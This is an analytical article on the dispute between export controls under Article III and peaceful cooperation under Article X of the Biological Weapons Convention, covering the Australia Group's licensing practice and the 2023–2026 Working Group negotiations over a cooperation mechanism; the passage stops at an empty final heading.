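# Export controls and peaceful cooperation in the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group

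## What Articles III and X require, and how the Working Group came to negotiate over them

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. Article III forbids its members to help anyone acquire such weapons, and Article X promises them the fullest possible exchange in biology for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries hold that Western export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or knowledge abroad, break the promise in Article X. The governments that run the controls answer that Article III requires them to do so. Since 2023, both sides have argued the issue in a Working Group open to every member of the treaty.

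### The two articles

Under Article III, states undertake "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly" anything that Article I bans, and "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire it. Article I bans microbes and toxins whenever their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as well as weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article III does not use the words "export" or "licence". Ordinary laboratory equipment is not designed for hostile use, so Article III covers it mainly through the duty not to assist.

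The first paragraph of Article X gives states both a duty to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes and a right to take part in it. Members "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in applying biology to the prevention of disease. The second paragraph requires states to implement the Convention "in a manner designed to avoid hampering the economic or technological development" of its members or their cooperation in peaceful biology, which expressly includes trade in production equipment. It ends with the words "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", which include Article III. The drafters do not seem to have worried much about how the two articles fit together. *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill and Garzón Maceda, 2022) notes that Article X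 got limited attention during the original negotiation and has since grown more important and more divisive.

The two articles conflict because most of what a weapons programme needs, a vaccine plant needs too. Such goods are called dual-use because they have both peaceful and military uses. A fermenter, for example, is a vessel that keeps microbes warm, fed and stirred while they multiply. A factory can use one to grow bacteria for an animal vaccine, and a military laboratory can grow anthrax in the same model. A culture of a dangerous microbe can likewise be used to develop a vaccine or to spread disease. As Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) stress in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty's prohibition depends on purpose, not on particular things or amounts. A customs officer therefore cannot tell a lawful fermenter from an unlawful one by sight. The exporting government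 has to judge the buyer and what the buyer might do with the machine years later. It may assist a weapons programme if it is too trusting, but excessive suspicion keeps a vaccine plant from equipment that Article X was meant to help it get.

Neither article settles who makes that judgement. In practice the exporting government makes it alone, under its own law. The articles do not set a standard of evidence or require the government to explain a denial (the usual term for a refusal to license an export), and a buyer whose export is denied has nowhere to appeal.

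The nearest thing to a remedy is Article V, under which members consult one another about problems in applying the treaty. Revill and Garzón Maceda see it as a partial route for complaints about particular denials, though they concede that it is unlikely to satisfy everyone. Governments can meet under Article V, but nobody has the power to rule on their dispute. Russia used it in September 2022 to press allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, and most of the UN Security Council later found the allegations unconvincing. Lentzos recounts in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that a year later the United States regarded the matter as "completed and closed", while Russia maintained that its questions remained unanswered. A dispute over a refused export, such as a fermenter, would have lower stakes but could also end unresolved.

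The complaint about Article X has two parts. CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from BWC meetings, describes delegations that regard the denial of a licence for peaceful goods as contrary to Article X. Some delegations also hold that the article is incompatible with economic sanctions, which they call "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for sanctions that states impose without a UN mandate. A denial concerns one sale to one buyer, while sanctions can cut off a whole country, whatever it wants to buy. Delegations on the other side reply that materials with both peaceful and hostile uses are difficult to control, which answers the complaint about denials much better than the complaint about sanctions.

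### What the Review Conferences added

Roughly every five years, the treaty's members hold a Review Conference to examine how the treaty is working. When they all agree, they adopt a Final Declaration that records their shared understanding of each article. The most important passage on export controls in these declarations is in the Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Final Document*, adopted in December 2011.

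Under Article III, the conference called on all members to have "effective national export controls", so that governments authorise transfers "only when the intended use is for purposes not prohibited". It also reiterated that states "should not use the provisions of this Article" to restrict transfers of knowledge, technology, equipment or materials for purposes consistent with the treaty.

The two paragraphs are compatible when the buyer's intentions are known, because the government can license the peaceful sale and refuse the hostile one. They conflict when the exporter is unsure. "Only when" suggests that doubt counts against the sale, while "should not" suggests that doubt alone is a poor reason to stop it. The conference did not state how much doubt justifies a denial, so both sides could quote its text in support of their positions.

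Both sentences were already in the 2006 declaration. The Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), compiled midway through the meeting, reprints the relevant parts. The 2006 text also had a broader version of the second sentence under Article X, saying that states should not use any provision of the Convention to restrict peaceful transfers. The 2011 declaration has no such paragraph under Article X, but it urges governments to review their transfer rules for consistency with "all the articles of the Convention". An exporter can read that phrase as a reminder of Article III and a buyer as a reminder of Article X. The wording shifted slightly in the exporting states' favour in 2011, though the narrower sentence remained under Article III.

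Later drafts did not settle the dispute either. A draft text for the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2012) proposed that members "balance" the two articles and promote "appropriate export controls", which left open which controls were appropriate. By 2022 members could not agree even on wording of this kind. A committee of the Ninth Review Conference spent eleven meetings going through the treaty article by article without reaching consensus, and the conference closed with no Final Declaration.

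### Regional groups and the consensus rule

Members prepare for these meetings in regional groups, each with a coordinator who speaks for it. The largest is the Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States, which has 125 members according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*. Most are developing countries, and the "other states" include China, which is not a member of the Non-Aligned Movement itself. The Western Group has 33 members, including Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, and the Eastern European Group has 26. Russia left the Eastern European Group in 2022 and now forms a "Group of One". The lists are slightly out of date, since the treaty now has 189 members, but the groups' relative sizes are still about right.

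The Working Group takes its decisions by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. Neither the Non-Aligned group nor the exporting states can outvote the other, and a single government can block a text that everyone else supports. In December 2024 the chair proposed that a Special Conference, an extra meeting with authority to act before the next Review Conference, should decide on the two new bodies that the Working Group was designing. According to CBW Events, one delegation stopped the proposal on the session's second-to-last evening, although many others wanted to continue.

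The groups are also less united than their joint statements suggest. Georgia, Malawi, Norway and the Philippines, for example, have written joint proposals across group lines on cooperation under Article X, according to Littlewood and Lentzos. They describe China, Iran and Russia as the main advocates of a single legally binding agreement. They say Iran cares most about access to technology and peaceful cooperation, and mainly criticizes sanctions. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union tend to prefer step-by-step improvements to existing arrangements.

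### The Working Group's mandate and timetable

The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) set up the Working Group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" for strengthening the treaty. The mention of legally binding measures reopened a subject that had been largely closed since talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001.

The members attached the condition that any measure should support international cooperation, research and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts". CBW Events traces this clause to the tension over Article X. A state that regards export controls as a negative impact could invoke the clause against almost any new security measure that touches trade.

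The mandate covers seven topics. The members allotted 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026, 60 in all. The group divided up the days at a two-day organisational meeting in March 2023. Littlewood and Lentzos give the plan; the first seven rows are the topics in the mandate.

| Subject | Days planned |
|---|---|
| Compliance and verification | 10 |
| International cooperation and assistance under Article X | 8 |
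| Scientific and technological developments | 8 |
| Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII (help for a state that a treaty violation has endangered) | 7 |
| Confidence-building and transparency | 5 |
| National implementation | 5 |
| Organisation, institutions and finance | 4 |
| The two mechanisms | 4 |
| Issues common to all topics | 4 |
| Leftover work and the final report | 5 |

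The "two mechanisms" are new standing bodies, and the conference asked the Working Group to recommend how to establish them. The cooperation mechanism would support the full implementation of Article X. The science mechanism would review developments in biology and advise members on them. According to CBW Events, the promise of a cooperation mechanism was key to getting consensus in 2022. That helps to explain why delegations have treated the two bodies as a pair ever since. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes negotiators mirroring elements of one mechanism in the other because some delegates believe both need equal prominence in the package.

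The conference had urged the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", the fiftieth anniversary of the treaty's entry into force, but the seventh session closed that December without a final report. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, called an extra session for February 2026. Its five days came out of the two weeks planned for August, so the group gained no meeting time. After the August session, five of the 60 days remained, and the group will use them at its tenth session, from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it adopts a report, the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, can decide what to do with it.

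### The colour-coded draft

The negotiators work on a single document, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The chair developed it from a "rolling text" of proposals on all seven topics ahead of the seventh session. One annex contains the measures on those topics, and each mechanism has its own annex.

Colours show how far delegations have agreed on each passage. Green marks text agreed in formal session, and yellow marks text agreed only in informal consultations. Text without colour is still open, and square brackets enclose proposals that some delegations have not accepted. Even green text is provisional. According to CBW Events, delegations agree to it *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole text; if they do not, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted.

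By late August 2026, green and yellow text made up 93.5% of the draft, according to a figure from the treaty's secretariat cited in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This measures the quantity of text, not its difficulty, and under the consensus rule disagreement over the last few per cent can block the whole draft. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that month that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

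Restrictions on transfers were among the last issues on which negotiators made progress. In August, a small group under Indian and Norwegian facilitators discussed unilateral coercive measures, including a paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers. CBW Events reports that delegations accepted the paragraph after negotiators rewrote it to recall understandings from earlier Review Conferences. They also agreed on one of its two sub-paragraphs and left the other open for December.

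## The Australia Group: the charge of discrimination and the defence

The disputed export controls began with chemicals. In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, was then heavily used in the textile industry, according to *Four Decades of the Australia Group* from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. A declassified CIA report, cited in Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, put Iranian casualties from Iraq's chemical weapons at more than 50,000. Several supplier countries introduced export controls, but according to the Australia Group's *History* these differed between countries and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the controls, which 15 countries and the European Commission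 attended in Brussels in June 1985.

The group added biological weapons to its remit in 1991 and now has 42 member countries, most of them European, plus the European Union. Russia and China are not members. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) explains that a country can join only if it is a party to both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties, runs effective export controls, makes, exports or transships goods on the group's lists, and has the agreement of every existing member. Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined since 2007. A country can also declare on its own that it will follow the group's rules, which makes it an "adherent" without a vote or a seat. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025.

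The group has no treaty and no legal powers. Its members agree on five lists of goods, and each member writes them into its own law. The UK government (2025) marks these entries in its national control list with the letter A. This process can be slow in the United States, where a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued in December 2024 adopted decisions from as far back as the group's first meeting of 2023. One list covers equipment, including certain freeze-dryers and DNA synthesizers. Another, the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), includes Ebola, chikungunya and foot-and-mouth disease, which health and veterinary services also deal with routinely in many of the countries that object to the controls.

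### A fermenter order, step by step

Suppose a veterinary institute in a country outside the Australia Group wants a 50-litre fermenter to make a cattle vaccine, and orders one from a manufacturer in a member country. The group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters with a total internal volume of 20 litres or more, so the manufacturer needs a licence from its government. A 15-litre model would normally need none, although the group's experts want industry to be alert to small fermenters, especially when a buyer orders several. The government can also use what officials call a catch-all control to require a licence for an unlisted machine if it suspects a link to a weapons programme.

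The manufacturer applies to its own government, which weighs the order against the factors in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). Officials consider whether another government has previously denied the institute an export, whether the institute has diverted an earlier purchase to another use, and whether it can store and handle the machine securely. They also assess the institute's country, including the aims of the state's biological activities and the quality of its export controls. Finally, they look at any middlemen and the risk that the institute will resell the machine.

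Under the Australia Group's guidelines, a government must refuse the export of a fermenter if it judges, "on the basis of all available, persuasive information", that the fermenter is meant for weapons or terrorism, or that there is a "significant risk of diversion". The guidelines do not define "significant" and leave the decision to the government's "sole and sovereign judgment".

If the government grants the licence, the supplier can ship the fermenter, perhaps on condition that the institute asks permission before reselling it. The licence also covers the technical information the institute needs to install, run and repair the fermenter.

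If the government refuses, it notifies the other members in confidence. The institute might then try a manufacturer in a second member country. Under the "no undercut" rule, that country's government can license an "essentially identical" sale to the same buyer only after consulting the government that refused, unless the first denial has lapsed. It can still approve the sale, so the first government has no veto. But approval could mean a disagreement with an ally over a single fermenter, which many governments would presumably rather avoid. The institute can also look for a supplier outside the group, where the rule does not apply. The guidelines do not require anyone to tell the institute why it lost the sale.

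### The charge

Iran, the victim of chemical weapons that Iraq made with purchased materials, is now among the system's most persistent critics. Ali Bahreini (2025), its ambassador in Geneva, told the treaty's members in December 2025 that sanctions and unilateral coercive measures are "clearly incompatible with the obligations under Article X" and that the states responsible must lift them. Bahreini did not mention the Australia Group by name, but called for a binding agreement that would, among other things, "regulate multilateral and agreed export controls". He also urged members to stop sending biological agents, equipment and technology to countries that have not joined the treaty. Iran therefore accepts export controls in principle, but objects when some of the treaty's members write them alone and apply them to the others.

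The Non-Aligned group's 2016 action plan, which Revill and Garzón Maceda quote, calls for a procedure to settle disputes when one member has "restricted and/or denied" another's access to medicines, vaccines, diagnostics or related equipment, possibly with a standing body to run it. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report of the 2018 Meeting of Experts on strengthening national implementation* (2018) records some states' argument that Article III and Article IV, which covers national laws, should not be used to restrict transfers of knowledge or equipment. Venezuela spoke for the Non-Aligned group at that meeting. Some states made the argument again at an experts' meeting in 2021, according to the Meeting of States Parties.

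The strongest version of the charge starts from the treaty's bargain, in which a country gives up biological weapons for good and acquires a right to trade in peaceful biology. Yet other countries decide which goods need permission, in meetings it cannot attend. Its laboratories can lose an order because of information they never see, and they have nowhere to appeal. The group's promise to leave peaceful trade alone is also narrow. Its guidelines are not meant to impede trade that "could not contribute" to weapons or terrorism, but almost any fermenter could. Article X protects exchange for peaceful purposes, a much wider category.

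### The replies

Members answer the complaint about a closed club by saying that the lists are public, that any country may adopt them, and that many have. This answer gained weight in 2004, when UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged every state to maintain effective export controls. According to Brockmann, most of the countries that have since set up such systems use some version of the group's lists. A buyer can therefore find out in advance which goods need a licence, but it still has no say in what goes on the lists, and a country that only imports such goods cannot qualify for membership. The critics are right on this point, and their complaint is more pressing now that more countries apply rules they had no part in writing.

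Members also deny that the group itself refuses exports to anyone. In its June 2026 statement, the Australia Group (2026) stressed that participants keep "sovereign control over their licensing and enforcement measures" and assess the risks for themselves. That is legally correct, but in practice the notices of denial and the no-undercut rule give one government's refusal some force in 41 other countries, so a buyer has reason to feel that it faces a bloc.

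The defence of secrecy is practical, since explaining a refusal can reveal how a government learned about a buyer or expose a company's business. Exporting governments oppose appeals because they regard Article III as a duty on each state, which they cannot hand over to a committee that might decide wrongly. These are decent reasons to keep files confidential and leave the final decision to each government, but they do not explain why a government could not at least tell an institute that its storage was too insecure, so that the institute could fix it.

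The members' defence is strongest when it justifies suspicion of other parties to the BWC. Article III makes no exception for transfers to those parties, and joining a treaty has not always ensured compliance. Iraq's chemical attacks violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the BWC. The BWC also has no inspectors who could confirm that a suspected country is complying. The Australia Group (2007) has argued that coordination helps its members meet their treaty obligations by stopping would-be proliferators from exploiting differences between national rules.

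It is harder to say whether the members apply that suspicion evenly. In their 2002 plenary statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, they referred to the "non-discriminatory application" of licensing. A 1996 chronology from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency described them as "sharing information on target countries", and the 2026 statement mentions concerns about Russia, Iran and North Korea, all parties to the BWC. Both descriptions can be true if the same test, applied fairly, gives different results for different countries, but outsiders cannot check this because they never see the cases.

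### How many exports do governments refuse?

Western governments often reply that they refuse very few exports. The Australia Group publishes no count of its members' denials, so this claim can't be checked against a public total. Individual governments can include figures in their voluntary reports on Article X, and UNODA's *National Article X reports* lists reports from the United States and the United Kingdom for 2024. Amanda Moodie, who regularly serves on the US delegation, writes in Revill and Garzón Maceda's collection that the American reports give the share of biotechnology and life-science exports that need a licence. That share indicates how much trade the rules affect, but not how many exports are refused, let alone how many orders never led to an application.

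Those missing orders may matter most. Richard Lennane, a former head of the treaty's secretariat, argues in the same collection that health workers and researchers in many developing countries routinely struggle to get reagents and equipment, and that an actual denial is almost never the cause. A supplier may decide that the paperwork costs more than a small order is worth, even when the licence is certain, and may not apply if there is any doubt about the outcome. Freight companies sometimes refuse biological cargo, particularly to less profitable destinations. Lennane blames the combined effect of export controls and transport safety and security rules rather than any single government.

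If Lennane is right, both sides have been wrong to focus on the number of denials. A low number does not show that trade flows freely, because companies mostly apply for export licences when they expect to get them. The dispute procedure that the Non-Aligned group wants would also miss most of the problem, since it would deal with formal restrictions and denials, and a buyer whose supplier never applied has no denial to contest. Lennane describes this pattern as an informed observer but does not measure its size. There are no figures here from either side on the harm to research or public health, and Lennane's own proposal begins with collecting some. Governments would learn more from a survey of abandoned orders and delivery times, comparing buyers inside and outside the Australia Group, than from another exchange about denials.

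Biotechnology has spread to more countries, and SIPRI's *Preventing biological weapons proliferation* (2026) reports that the volume of transfers subject to export controls is growing, particularly for software and technology.

### The protocol talks, 1995 to 2001

The treaty's members had a chance to settle the matter when they negotiated a protocol, a supplementary agreement that would have added verification. They had recently had the same dispute over chemicals. Non-aligned states had argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on economic development would rule out barriers to the chemical trade, while Australia Group members insisted that their controls were consistent with it. In the protocol talks, some delegations wanted to abolish all restrictions on transfers between parties, and others doubted that controls would still be needed once verification was in place. The latter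 view has some merit, because inspectors can find out what an exporting government would otherwise have to guess. But it depends on inspections good enough to detect cheating, and the negotiators never agreed on any.

The Non-Aligned group also wanted a Cooperation Committee to promote and review work under Article X. Many delegations could accept a body that arranged training or shared information, but resisted one that might judge how well governments carried out the article or prescribe new measures.

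The hardest deadlock was over denials of export licences. Revill and Garzón Maceda write that Western states would not surrender licensing decisions to any international body, while Non-Aligned states insisted on a mechanism to settle disputes. In November 2000 China, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan suggested consultation and clarification as a first step. India and Mexico later joined the Australia Group, so a government can evidently object to how denials work without rejecting the controls themselves.

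The chair of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. Under its Article 14, a country could take a concern about Article X to the protocol's Executive Council, which could "review" it and possibly "make recommendations to the States Parties concerned". The council could not overturn an export denial, but the exporter would have had to defend its decision in front of others. This would have given buyers more than they had before, though much less than the Non-Aligned group had asked for. In May 2001 China, Cuba, Iran and four other states called for a return to the earlier draft.

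The United States then rejected the whole text in July, including Tóth's compromise on denials. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave as an overarching concern the "inherent difficulty of crafting a mechanism" suited to biological weapons (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025), an objection that went well beyond export controls. In 2025, Iran's Bahreini was still blaming the United States for blocking a binding agreement.

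### Later compromises and the General Assembly

A later idea was to move export controls inside the treaty. The chair's summary of the 2018 experts' meeting lists a proposal for a "non-proliferation export control and international cooperation regime" under the BWC, along with a "reassurance mechanism" to monitor transfers. This would answer the complaint about the closed club, since every BWC member would help to write the rules. But if the treaty's usual consensus rule applied, every member could also veto them, including any government the rules were meant to restrain. Exporting states have little reason to accept such a veto.

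The proposals in Revill and Garzón Maceda's collection, published by the UN's disarmament research institute in 2022, are more modest. The editors suggest clearer steps and deadlines for consultations under Article V. Moodie would encourage governments to report licence denials as well as the aid they give. Lennane wants a working group or committee to study what impedes access to biological goods and recommend remedies. Its mandate would expressly exclude individual licensing decisions and sanctions disputes. Lennane observes that Western governments fear a cooperation committee would overrule them on behalf of a "rogue state", and that this fear leads them to dismiss the ordinary difficulties of everyone else.

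Lennane's plan looks the most promising of these because it addresses orders that never reach a licensing office and would not require any government to give up control of its decisions. But it would not help a buyer who has been denied a licence, and Iran is unlikely to accept a body that could not discuss sanctions.

Brockmann thinks the group could do more on its own, such as publishing practical guidance and explaining what adherents gain. Other export control groups already publish such guidance, and it would require little of the members. But it would help governments run controls more than it would help laboratories buy equipment.

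China took the argument to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a text. The Assembly adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Russia, Pakistan and Venezuela were among the 14 sponsors of the first draft. Many governments understood the resolutions as an attack on the Australia Group and on the similar groups for nuclear, missile and conventional military technology. None of the Australia Group's 42 members voted for any of them. India abstained each time, and Argentina abstained twice before voting against the third.

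These Assembly resolutions are not binding, and they cover far more than biology. Brockmann attributes support for them to a range of grievances, from sanctions to particular licensing decisions, so the votes are weak evidence of what governments think of the Australia Group. Kazakhstan, for example, voted for all three when it was the group's only adherent.

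## The cooperation mechanism: may it examine refused exports?

The Working Group's argument over export denials has centred on the proposed cooperation mechanism, which would give the treaty's members a regular place to discuss Article X. Cuba, Venezuela and several other states wanted the mechanism to assess denials, but exporting states refused. By the end of the August 2026 session, negotiators were working on a compromise that would let governments discuss obstacles to cooperation without judging individual denials.

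### Who would run the mechanism, and who would pay for it

The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 would set up two bodies. The Advisory Group would include every member of the treaty and meet for up to a day during the annual Meeting of States Parties. The Steering Group would be a committee of 20 states from all regions, though Australia's delegate spoke of 25 in August 2026. It would meet for four days a year to review project proposals and would recommend a programme of projects. The Advisory Group could approve the programme only as a single package, so members could not reject one country's project and pass the rest.

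A project might train laboratory staff, buy diagnostic equipment or improve disease surveillance. It might also help a country carry out Article III, which could include setting up export controls. The draft encourages the least developed countries and small island states to pay 5% of a project's cost, and other recipients 10%. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports concerns that some recipients would find it difficult to pay their share.

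An approved project would not come with an export licence. If the fund paid for the veterinary institute's fermenter, the manufacturer would still need its own government's permission to ship it. A government could approve the project in Geneva and later refuse the export, so recipients have a practical reason to want the mechanism to examine denials.

The fund has become weaker during the talks. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports India's recollection that the discussion began with assessed contributions, which are members' compulsory dues, and moved to voluntary ones in the search for consensus. Under the October 2025 draft, assessed contributions would pay only for the Steering Group's annual meeting, so the group would have no guaranteed money to allocate.

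Members disagree about who may give to the voluntary fund and what donors should get in return. The October 2025 draft offered an observer's seat in the Steering Group, with the right to speak, to any state or intergovernmental organisation that gave at least 10% of the fund's target. Foundations, universities and companies would have had to give 20%. By August 2026, the text under discussion would have let every member state observe. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 18 August, Russia objected that such arrangements could look like "buying seats", and the chair complained of an attitude of "I pay, I go". South Korea, Sweden and Australia wanted to keep the Steering Group small. Samoa answered that small states lack the staff to serve on it and need another way to join discussions of their own projects. France offered to drop the observers' right to speak, and India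 suggested sending non-state donors to the Advisory Group instead.

The United States objected to taking money from anyone except treaty members, because corporate donors would have conflicts of interest. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands had warned the day before that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. The American worry is reasonable, since a company that sells laboratory equipment could profit from projects that buy it. But the draft already required members to approve each outside donor by a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects, so the United States could have blocked any company it distrusted. Canada and South Africa tried to mediate both disputes and reported on the last day that they had found no consensus.

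### How transfers entered the draft

Members submitted at least 13 working papers on cooperation to the August 2023 session, three of them from Iran, according to CBW Events. Facilitators from Canada and the Philippines produced an outline of the mechanism in late 2024. That December, the chair included much of it in a proposal for a Special Conference, but Russia blocked the proposal. The rolling text of July 2025 left out both mechanisms because the chair was handling them separately.

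The October 2025 draft addressed transfers in the preamble to the decision that would create the cooperation mechanism. The preamble quoted both of the disputed sentences from the 2011 declaration, on peaceful transfers and on national export controls, and recalled that members can consult under Article V. Neither side lost anything by quoting both, because a preamble gives the reasons for a decision and contains no instructions. The operative part allowed members to raise "opportunities and obstacles" in the Advisory Group but did not mention export denials. Annex I, which contains the measures on the seven topics, had no paragraph on transfer restrictions.

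By August 2026, Annex II included a provision that would have had the mechanism assess refused exports (paragraph 2), and Annex I included one on governments' restrictions on transfers (paragraph 7). India, which together with Norway took on the job of finding a compromise, told the plenary on 20 August that the wording the two had received came from a single delegation and that members had barely discussed it. The transcript (United Nations, 2026) does not identify the delegation.

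The chair grouped both paragraphs in a cluster headed unilateral coercive measures, according to the United Nations' *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Negotiators therefore had to deal with export denials and sanctions together. Although Cuba has its own reasons to care about sanctions, it complained that the debate had focused on them too much, when the text also gave developing countries in general a chance to describe the obstacles they face.

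### Assessing denials

Sub-paragraph (a) of the Annex II paragraph dealt with obstacles and challenges to cooperation. Sub-paragraph (b) would have had the mechanism "consider and assess denials" and recommend ways to prevent them. The veterinary institute's government could have raised the refusal of the fermenter in Geneva, and the exporting government would have had to answer questions about it in front of other members.

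On 18 August, Australia asked for the whole paragraph to be deleted. Its delegate argued that the mechanism should not review sovereign decisions, that denials concern the end user rather than the country, and that "an approval system is not robust without the option to deny". The United States, Japan and Spain also wanted the paragraph deleted. Canada objected only to (b), arguing that the BWC is "not an export control regime", and the Netherlands could accept (a).

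Cuba replied that the paragraph covered only peaceful cooperation, and offered to add "opportunities" to the text on obstacles. Niger, Togo and Venezuela wanted to keep the paragraph, and Belarus saw no conflict between it and states' sovereign rights. An unnamed delegate, probably from Iran, argued that a mechanism that could not assess export denials would not be "full and effective". The transcripts are machine-generated and often omit speakers' names, though the chair's calls usually show who was speaking.

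Cuba's reply assumes the point in dispute, because an exporter that refuses to supply a fermenter is usually unsure that the use is peaceful. Australia's sovereignty argument is also weaker than it sounds, because the paragraph provided for recommendations and would not have let anyone overturn a denial. Members had not settled whether the mechanism would work by consensus, but if it did, an exporter could have blocked a recommendation about itself.

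A more serious difficulty is that members would need the exporter's reasons to assess a denial, and governments keep those reasons confidential. Without them, the mechanism would have only the two governments' conflicting claims.

### The India–Norway compromise

The chair first asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to find new wording for the paragraph on denials. India and Norway then took over and held three consultations on 18 and 19 August. The United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany disagreed with Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China. India told the plenary that it had tried to keep the concern about obstacles while respecting national decisions.

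In the version India presented on 20 August, the Advisory Group would be a forum for transparency and confidence. Members would discuss opportunities and obstacles, share lessons, submit national reports and consider how to address challenges. The group would then produce a factual report. India's description did not include assessing export denials.

This would make the mechanism a place to describe a pattern rather than contest one refusal. Like Lennane's proposal, it would do more for buyers whose suppliers never apply for a licence than for an institute whose fermenter a government has refused to license. Exporting states were also giving up little, because another part of Annex II, already green, let members raise obstacles in the Advisory Group. A government could therefore complain there about a denial whatever happened to paragraph 2, though it could not make the group investigate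 or respond.

Members also agreed on 18 August to encourage governments to report to the Advisory Group every two years on how they implement Article X. The wording took up much of the morning because the English text of the 2011 declaration asked for reports "biannually", which can mean twice a year. India wanted to reproduce the original word, and the United Kingdom feared that readers would then think members had cut back their reporting. The secretariat pointed out that very few states send such reports. If exporting governments sent them regularly and included licensing figures, the Advisory Group would have some of the numbers that both sides now lack.

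On the last afternoon, delegations argued over single words. Cuba wanted the group to address "obstacles" instead of "challenges", or both. In the facilitators' text, the Advisory Group "should" provide its factual report. In the United Nations transcript, the United States notes that an earlier version had "may" and worries about what "should" would imply. Iran asked for "will", Germany backed "may", and France preferred to leave all three options open. An unnamed delegation would not accept paragraph 2 while related text remained in brackets.

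If the text says the Advisory Group "may" report, the group would decide each time whether to do so, and under a consensus rule one exporting state could block the report. "Should" would create an expectation to report, but members could decline without breaking a commitment. "Will" would commit them to a report, though they could still dispute any part of it. It would also give critics of export controls a regular record of obstacles to cite at Review Conferences. Exporting states would risk fairly little by accepting "will", since they would keep their say over the contents, and a factual record should help them if denials are as rare as they say.

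### National rules on transfers

Paragraph 7 of Annex I concerns what governments do under their own laws. India presented a first compromise on it late on 18 August. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* records that India replaced contested terms in the opening with a reference to restrictions and limitations on transfers, which it deliberately kept vague "instead of talking about any particular measures". India took sub-paragraph (a) from the Chemical Weapons Convention and sub-paragraph (b) from the BWC Review Conferences of 2006, 2011 and 2016.

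The opening and sub-paragraph (a) turned green on 21 August. The opening recalls what earlier Review Conferences understood about transfer restrictions that are inconsistent with the treaty. Sub-paragraph (a) urges members to avoid hampering economic development and peaceful cooperation in biology. Cuba had secured the words "for peaceful purposes" in place of "purposes not prohibited under this Convention", although the chair wondered who would decide what was peaceful. Since (a) closely follows Article X, it would add little to members' existing obligations. A country under sanctions could cite the opening to challenge them, and the government that imposed them could answer that its restrictions are consistent with the treaty.

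Sub-paragraph (b) calls on members to make sure their national rules on transfers are consistent with the Convention. It almost passed on 20 August. Russia proposed a shorter ending and the United States agreed, but the United States also proposed a new sub-paragraph (c) describing national transfer controls as important for preventing the spread of biological weapons. The chair had just declared (b) agreed when China objected. China said it was reacting to the American addition and wanted (b) to require consistency with Article X. Iran also asked for a mention of export control regimes.

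The next day, the small group returned with the wording "consistent with the Convention, including inter alia Article X", but the reference to export control systems was still in dispute. India reported that everyone in the group could accept the mention of Article X. In the plenary, however, the United States objected that naming Article X without Article III or VII made the text unbalanced. France, Germany, Japan and the chair also preferred to refer only to the Convention, and the chair argued that singling out one article diminishes the rest. Cuba, China and Iran answered that the section is about Article X. Belarus added that "inter alia" (among other things) keeps all the articles on the same legal level.

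Belarus is right about the law, so the extra words would create no new duty. But a complaining government could use them to ask an exporter to show that it had checked its rules against Article X in particular, and an answer that cited only Article III would look incomplete. Mentioning export control systems would also make little legal difference, because rules on "international exchanges and transfers" already include them. It would, however, direct the sentence at the licensing laws of Australia Group members more openly than those members want.

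Several members of the Non-Aligned group did not side with Cuba and Iran. The United Nations transcript of 21 August shows Mali supporting "consistent with the Convention" without mentioning Article X, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo asking to preserve the first part of the sentence. Uganda, Tunisia and Côte d'Ivoire had preferred the broader wording the day before. Uganda's delegate argued that guidance tied to Article X could leave out help during an outbreak, which might come under Article VII. Tunisia pointed out that any discussion of transfers also involves Article III. South Korea, a member of the Western Group, was willing to consider naming Article X but opposed the reference to export controls. Some countries that expect to receive assistance evidently care more about having a text that covers every kind of help than about challenging exporters.

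### The American offer and Iran's reply

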